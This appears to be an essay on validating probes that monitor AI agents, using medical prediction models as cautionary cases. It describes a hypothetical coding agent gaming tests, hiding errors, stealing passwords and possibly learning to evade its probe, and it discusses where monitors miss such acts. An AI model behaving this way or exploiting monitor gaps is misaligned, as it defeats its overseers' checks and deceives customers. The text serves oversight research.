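Tests usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions. In test sets that included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied the share. One detector that the researchers trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% only 7.6% of its alarms were correct. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% as they changed the proportion of harmless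 sessions that resembled attacks. Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise tested their probes on sets that were half positive. Such sets are fine for measuring miss and false alarm rates but are a poor guide to precision in use.

Whether low precision matters depends on what an alarm does. Having 10,000 false alarms per million requests may be acceptable if each alarm sends the request to a second, more careful model, but it is not if each one suspends the user's account. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of attack rates, since developers seldom know the true rate. It also recommends reporting precision separately where the rates differ. If attacks made up one in 100 English requests and one in 1,000 Welsh requests, a probe with identical error rates in both languages would be right in 49% of its English alarms and 9% of its Welsh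 ones.

The miss rate is hard to measure from real traffic, because a million requests might contain only 100 attacks. The false alarm rate is easier to measure, because harmless requests are plentiful. To show that it is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 independent harmless requests with no alarms, and can collect that many for most widely used languages.

### Average or worst subgroup

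The average miss rate, weighted by each subgroup's share of attacks, predicts how many attacks a probe will miss if that mix stays the same. It is also the most precise figure a test can provide, because it uses every case.

The worst subgroup's miss rate is much noisier than the overall miss rate. In a test of 20 subgroups with 15 attacks each, a probe that truly misses 5% of attacks in every subgroup will appear to miss 20% or more in at least one of them about half the time. Lum and colleagues show that this noise makes common measures of the gap between groups exaggerate it, especially when some groups are small. A developer might then retrain a probe to fix a difference that doesn't exist, and make it worse on every subgroup. Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups instead, after subtracting the part due to chance.

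That corrected variance is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how badly a probe does in its weakest subgroup. Attackers can move to that subgroup, so the probe's miss rate there is the better figure to report for a claim about resisting attacks, with an upper bound and a correction for the number of subgroups. The average miss rate is better for harms without an adversary, as long as the developer also checks that no group of users gets much worse service.

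Developers can reduce the noise in the worst subgroup's figure by testing that subgroup again on new cases. For example, a probe might miss three of 15 attacks in one subgroup. If its true miss rate there is 5% and the first result was bad luck, it will miss about 15 of 300 new attacks. If the true rate is 20%, it will miss about 60.

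## How to specify a validation population in an AI safety case

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent that writes and runs software for hours with little supervision. A probe checks the agent's activations at every step for concealed wrongdoing, such as switching off a failing test and then reporting that the code works. The developer writes in its safety case, "Our probe catches 96% of concealed wrongdoing, so customers can let the agent work unsupervised."

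The 96% comes from 300 sessions, each on a different task, in which a copy of the agent committed wrongdoing that the developer had trained it to commit. Every session was in English and lasted about 20 steps. Customers will run sessions of 1,000 steps in dozens of languages, and the developer will not have deliberately trained the agent to commit any wrongdoing that occurs in them.

A specification with eight entries would show a reader how far the evidence is from the claim. The entries are the exact claim, the versions of the tool and the model, the intended-use population, the subgroups and the reasons for choosing them, the reference standard, the results, the cases not tested, and the events that would void the result. For each entry, there is a failure in medicine that shows why it is needed.

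### The exact claim

Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

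University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference in results to different definitions of sepsis prediction; Epic had not miscalculated. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored any alert that came after a clinician had already acted. Hospitals wanted the model to find patients whom doctors had overlooked, but Epic had shown only that it could recognise patients whom doctors were already treating. In later work described in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture.

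*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) states the general rule that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a result, not to the tool itself. The coding agent's developer should therefore write down who will act on an alarm, what they will do, and by when. If the probe flags a session only after the agent's code has gone live, it can help an investigation but can't prevent the harm.

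### Tool and model version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, so a hospital still using the old version could not rely on the new version's results.

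Even "version 2" is too vague, because each health system had fine-tuned the model on its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. If the first had used a threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases.

For a probe, the entry should identify the model release, any fine-tuning, and the probe's weights and threshold. It should also describe the software around the model, including its tools, memory and instructions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or this software too.

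### Intended-use population and subgroups

Manufacturers tested oximeters on healthy volunteers, but doctors relied on them for very ill patients. A developer can show a difference like this by describing the validation and deployment populations side by side, with real figures for the length, language and subject of sessions. For a new product, the deployment figures could come from a trial or a similar product.

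Session length alone can change a probe's error rates. The probe in the example flags a session if its score crosses the threshold at any step, and it wrongly flagged 15 of 3,000 harmless test sessions, or 0.5%. A 1,000-step session is as long as 50 of these test sessions, so the probe has 50 times as many chances to flag it wrongly. If those chances are independent, the probe will wrongly flag 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%, of harmless sessions of that length, even if it is as accurate at step 900 as at step 10.

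The choice of subgroups determines which weaknesses a test can reveal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals. Under a definition of sepsis common in research, the model's AUROC was 0.89 overall and 0.88 to 0.92 in each racial group, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases. Dividing patients only by race would not have revealed this weakness. The overall AUROC was higher because two-thirds of all visits were by people the emergency department sent home, few of whom had sepsis, and these cases were easy for the model.

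The developer should give a reason for each attribute it chooses. For the coding agent, the list should include session length, because other probes have failed on long inputs, and language, because a threshold set in one language can be wrong in another. It should also include the type of wrongdoing and how it was planted. The developer should date the list before seeing results, so that nobody can quietly drop a subgroup in which the probe did badly.

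### The reference standard

Dutta and colleagues tested a sepsis model on the same patients using three official or widely used definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the research definition, and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. A developer who could choose the definition after the test could raise the reported AUROC by 0.09 without improving the model.

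A tool can also succeed for the wrong reason even when the reference standard is correct. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched details such as the make of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently relied far more on how the hospital handled these patients than on their bones.

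A probe tested on planted wrongdoing might likewise detect traces of the training used to plant it. To check, the developer could use the same method to train another copy of the agent to do something odd but harmless, such as naming every variable after a fruit. If the probe flags many of that copy's sessions, its 96% result is weak evidence that it detects wrongdoing.

The entry should also explain how testers determined whether the agent had misbehaved in each subgroup. An agent trained to misbehave won't do so every time, so someone has to confirm from the logs that it did, and for a Korean session that person needs to read Korean.

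### Results with intervals

The overall figure in the example combines three types of wrongdoing.

| Planted wrongdoing | Sessions | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling tests | 150 | 3 | 2% | 5% |
| Hiding errors from the customer | 120 | 6 | 5% | 10% |
| Copying passwords | 30 | 3 | 10% | 24% |
| All | 300 | 12 | 4% | 6% |

The probe could be missing nearly a quarter of the password thefts, probably the most dangerous of the three. Correcting for the number of subgroups would raise these bounds by a few percentage points. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, and there are far fewer password sessions than that.

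The number of true cases should appear next to every interval, because an interval can mislead readers who don't know how many cases it rests on. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, one of 1,397 patients admitted from obstetric care had sepsis under the surveillance definition, and one did under the research definition. The AUROC was 0.04 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.05) under the surveillance definition and 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81) under the research definition. Both intervals look precise because the method resamples the patients in the study, so it can't show how a second sepsis patient would have scored.

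### Cases not tested

Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases in one health system and 30% at the University of Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining Michigan cases catches only about 42% of all Michigan cases. Readers can calculate this because the researchers reported how many patients they excluded.

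For this entry, the developer has to list the untested cases and decide what to do about each group. There are four options.

| Untested cases | Test them | Restrict the use | Rely on another safeguard | State the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions longer than 20 steps | Plant wrongdoing early, midway and late in 1,000-step sessions | Pause the agent every 20 steps until a person approves | Have a second model read the whole log | "The miss rate in long sessions is unknown" |
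| Languages other than English | Have native speakers write and label sessions | Allow unsupervised work only in English | Have a person review code from other sessions | "The probe may miss more in other languages" |
| Copies that customers have fine-tuned | Retest the probe on a sample of copies | Turn off unsupervised work after fine-tuning | Require the customer to review all code | "Fine-tuning may disable the probe" |
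| Wrongdoing that nobody planted | Label confirmed incidents as they occur | Keep the agent away from live systems | Limit its access to passwords and networks | "All tested wrongdoing was planted" |

The developer should test the long sessions, since it can generate as many as it likes. It can't generate wrongdoing that nobody planted, and confirmed incidents will be few and limited to those somebody noticed. For unplanted wrongdoing, limits on the agent's access are more useful because they work whatever the agent intends.

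A restriction helps only if the developer can enforce it. A limit on the number of steps is easy to enforce, but a restriction to English is harder, because a customer may give English instructions for code whose comments are all in Korean. Restrictions also leave cases that someone else has to cover. A hospital that ignores sepsis scores in the first hour still has to monitor those patients another way.

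A second safeguard can fail if it depends on the first. Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with a language model that judged only the prompts about which the probe was uncertain. The probe passed on about 8% of prompts, and the pair made fewer errors than either did alone. But if the probe confidently scores a harmful prompt as harmless, that prompt never reaches the language model. The developer should therefore send every session from an untested subgroup to the second model and measure that model's miss rate too.

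If the developer accepts a remaining risk, the specification should name who accepted it. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers give this decision to a "risk owner", who either accepts the risk or pays for more work to reduce it.

### Events that void the result

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The model had not changed, but the hospital's first Covid-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even correct alerts can disrupt a hospital short of staff.

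The coding agent's list of voiding events should therefore cover changes in use as well as changes to the software. It might include a new release, new tools for the agent, a launch in another country, an alarm rate outside a stated range, and any serious incident that the probe missed. It should also include training the agent on sessions that the probe flagged, because the agent might learn to evade detection by the probe instead of stopping the wrongdoing.

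Nurses notice when a clinical tool sends too many alerts, but nobody complains when it fails to send one. Similarly, if a probe starts missing more wrongdoing, the agent may just appear to be behaving better. To catch this, the developer could regularly feed a few sessions with known wrongdoing into the live monitoring system.

### Why validation is never finished

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a prediction model is never truly validated. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how their staff and equipment measure things, and both change over time. One test in a new hospital shows only how the model performed there at that time, and good results in dozens of hospitals would not guarantee a good result in the next. They add that every model eventually goes out of date, though usually nobody states when.

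Their example of ageing is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and only 2.8% died, so its overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. The AUROC did not steadily decline, so it did not reveal this growing error.

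The Epic model's record supports their argument. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what Wong and colleagues found, but a hospital could not have used those figures to choose a threshold. Wong and colleagues recommend that each health system test the model on its own patients.

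Hospital populations usually change over years, while an AI developer can replace a model overnight. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest a strict rule in a safety case for an imaginary robotics company that uses a coding agent. The claim expires after three months. If the company changes the underlying model, even from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent can't add code to the product until the company has revalidated it. This prevents the company from relying on old evidence by default.

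A full test for every update could be too slow, so the developer could agree a plan in advance, as the FDA allows for medical devices. After each update, the developer would replay stored sessions through the new model and check both error rates at the threshold in use. If either rate fell outside a stated range, the developer would repeat the full test. However, in a replay the new model reads another model's wrongdoing, and its activations may differ when it misbehaves itself. A major release therefore needs a test on freshly planted behaviour, even if both error rates stay within range in the replay.

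A developer can finish testing one version on one population, but the result is temporary. "Validated" is a poor word for this result because, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns, people may wrongly take the word to mean that a model is approved for use.

### The claim rewritten

With these entries complete, the coding agent's developer could replace its original sentence with this:

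> We tested version 2 of the probe on release 4.1 of the agent, in English sessions of about 20 steps. The probe missed 12 of 300 sessions in which the agent hid wrongdoing that we had trained into it, and wrongly flagged 15 of 3,000 harmless sessions. For trained-in wrongdoing, it may miss up to 5% of disabled tests, 10% of hidden errors and 24% of copied passwords. We use it to choose short English sessions for human review before the code goes live. We have not tested it on longer sessions, other languages or customers' fine-tuned copies, so a person must approve all code from those. We do not know how often it misses wrongdoing that was not trained in, so we limit the agent's access, and our chief safety officer has accepted the remaining risk. This claim expires in three months, or when we next change the agent or the probe, whichever comes first.

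Under the new claim, customers can no longer leave the agent unsupervised. The developer will lose sales, but the original evidence never supported unsupervised use. The developer can restore part of the claim fairly cheaply by testing long sessions.

### What an outside auditor should ask for

Published evaluations often omit details an auditor would need. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies use safety cases inconsistently and that missing details make evaluation reports hard to interpret. The table lists questions for the coding agent's developer and the minimum access an auditor would need to check the answers.

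| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| What decision rests on this result, and what result would have changed it? | The safety case and the record of the decision |
| Did the developer test the same model, probe, threshold and tools that customers use? | Configuration records from the test and from live use |
| How do the test sessions differ from real ones? | Summary statistics on real sessions |
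| Who chose the subgroups, and did anyone drop one later? | The dated test plan and all later versions |
| How did testers know that wrongdoing had occurred? | A sample of transcripts with labels, and a description of the planting |
| How many cases did the developer test, miss and exclude in each subgroup? | Results for each session |
| Does the probe work on cases the developer has never seen? | Permission to run new sessions through the agent and probe |
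| What has changed since the test? | The change log, alarm rates and incident reports |

Answering only one of these questions requires the auditor to run the model, and none requires the model's weights. Comparing the populations doesn't require access to customers' private sessions either, although the auditor may want to check the statistics against a few of them. Being able to run new sessions is still the most valuable kind of access, because a developer can't prepare for cases it hasn't seen.

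Time may be a bigger obstacle than access. Six people spent one day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case. At that pace, a review of the coding agent would finish just as the claim expired. An auditor could instead examine the testing procedure thoroughly once a year and quickly check the results after each update.

### What existing proposals already contain

Proposals for AI safety cases already include much of this specification. The review of Google DeepMind's case recommends that developers state the exact claim, the decision it supports, the model version, the setting, the thresholds, the period of validity and the changes that would void the case. It also calls for developers to explain why they believe their tests generalise to real use, and it describes several levels of access for reviewers. Barrett and colleagues add a description of what lies inside and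 outside the assured system. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of successive versions of safety cases, so that overseers could trace changes.

Reporting results by subgroup with confidence intervals comes from medicine, where it is part of the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. Kramár and colleagues nearly did this for the Gemini probes.

The remaining parts of the specification are inferences from the clinical cases and studies of probes. They include treating each planting method as a subgroup, testing the probe on a harmless planted quirk, requiring one of four decisions for every untested group, and feeding known wrongdoing into live monitoring. Each part has a precedent or a reason, but the specification as a whole is untested.

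### Objections

The specification requires a developer to limit its claim to what it has tested and to treat everything else as untested. The developer doesn't have to test every possible subgroup, since the list could be endless, especially once testers combine attributes. A short list of subgroups, chosen for good reasons, is acceptable if the claim is equally narrow. Even so, a probe may fail within a tested subgroup for a reason nobody thought to record.

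For a claim about resisting attackers, stress tests, in which experts try to defeat the probe, matter more than representative cases. Kramár and colleagues say that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe, and no sample of ordinary prompts would have shown that. But a stress test also has a population and needs the same entries, because its result depends on who attacked, for how long, and what they knew about the probe.

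Stress tests can also miss ordinary failures. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure involved an attempt to evade a monitor, so a developer that tested only for cunning sabotage could overlook a similar faulty change that passes the usual checks.

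Publishing gaps could help attackers. In the coding agent's case, a future model might also learn about the probe's gaps from its training data. The review of Google DeepMind's case recommends disclosing that restricted evidence exists, explaining its role in the argument, and showing it to trusted reviewers. The developer could publish which subgroups it tested and how many cases it used, but give the worst miss rates only to auditors. But secrecy can also keep users from learning about failures. Hospitals used Epic's proprietary model for years before outsiders published how many cases it missed. A developer should therefore withhold a figure only while it fixes the gap or protects the subgroup in another way.

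The most serious worry is that companies will fill in the form without thinking. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to justify a decision already made. Eight more entries could make this worse, especially if a language model writes them. Including entries that could prove the developer wrong gives some protection. For example, the developer could state in advance the miss rate at which it would stop relying on the probe, and let an auditor choose some of the test cases.

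Barrett and colleagues would also require a manager who approves a release to show in tests that they can explain the safety case, reason from it, make predictions with it, challenge it and revise it. For the coding agent, an auditor could ask the manager to predict the probe's miss rate on 50 new Korean sessions, then run the sessions to check. The researchers have designed these tests but not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear whether a manager could pass by memorising the answers.
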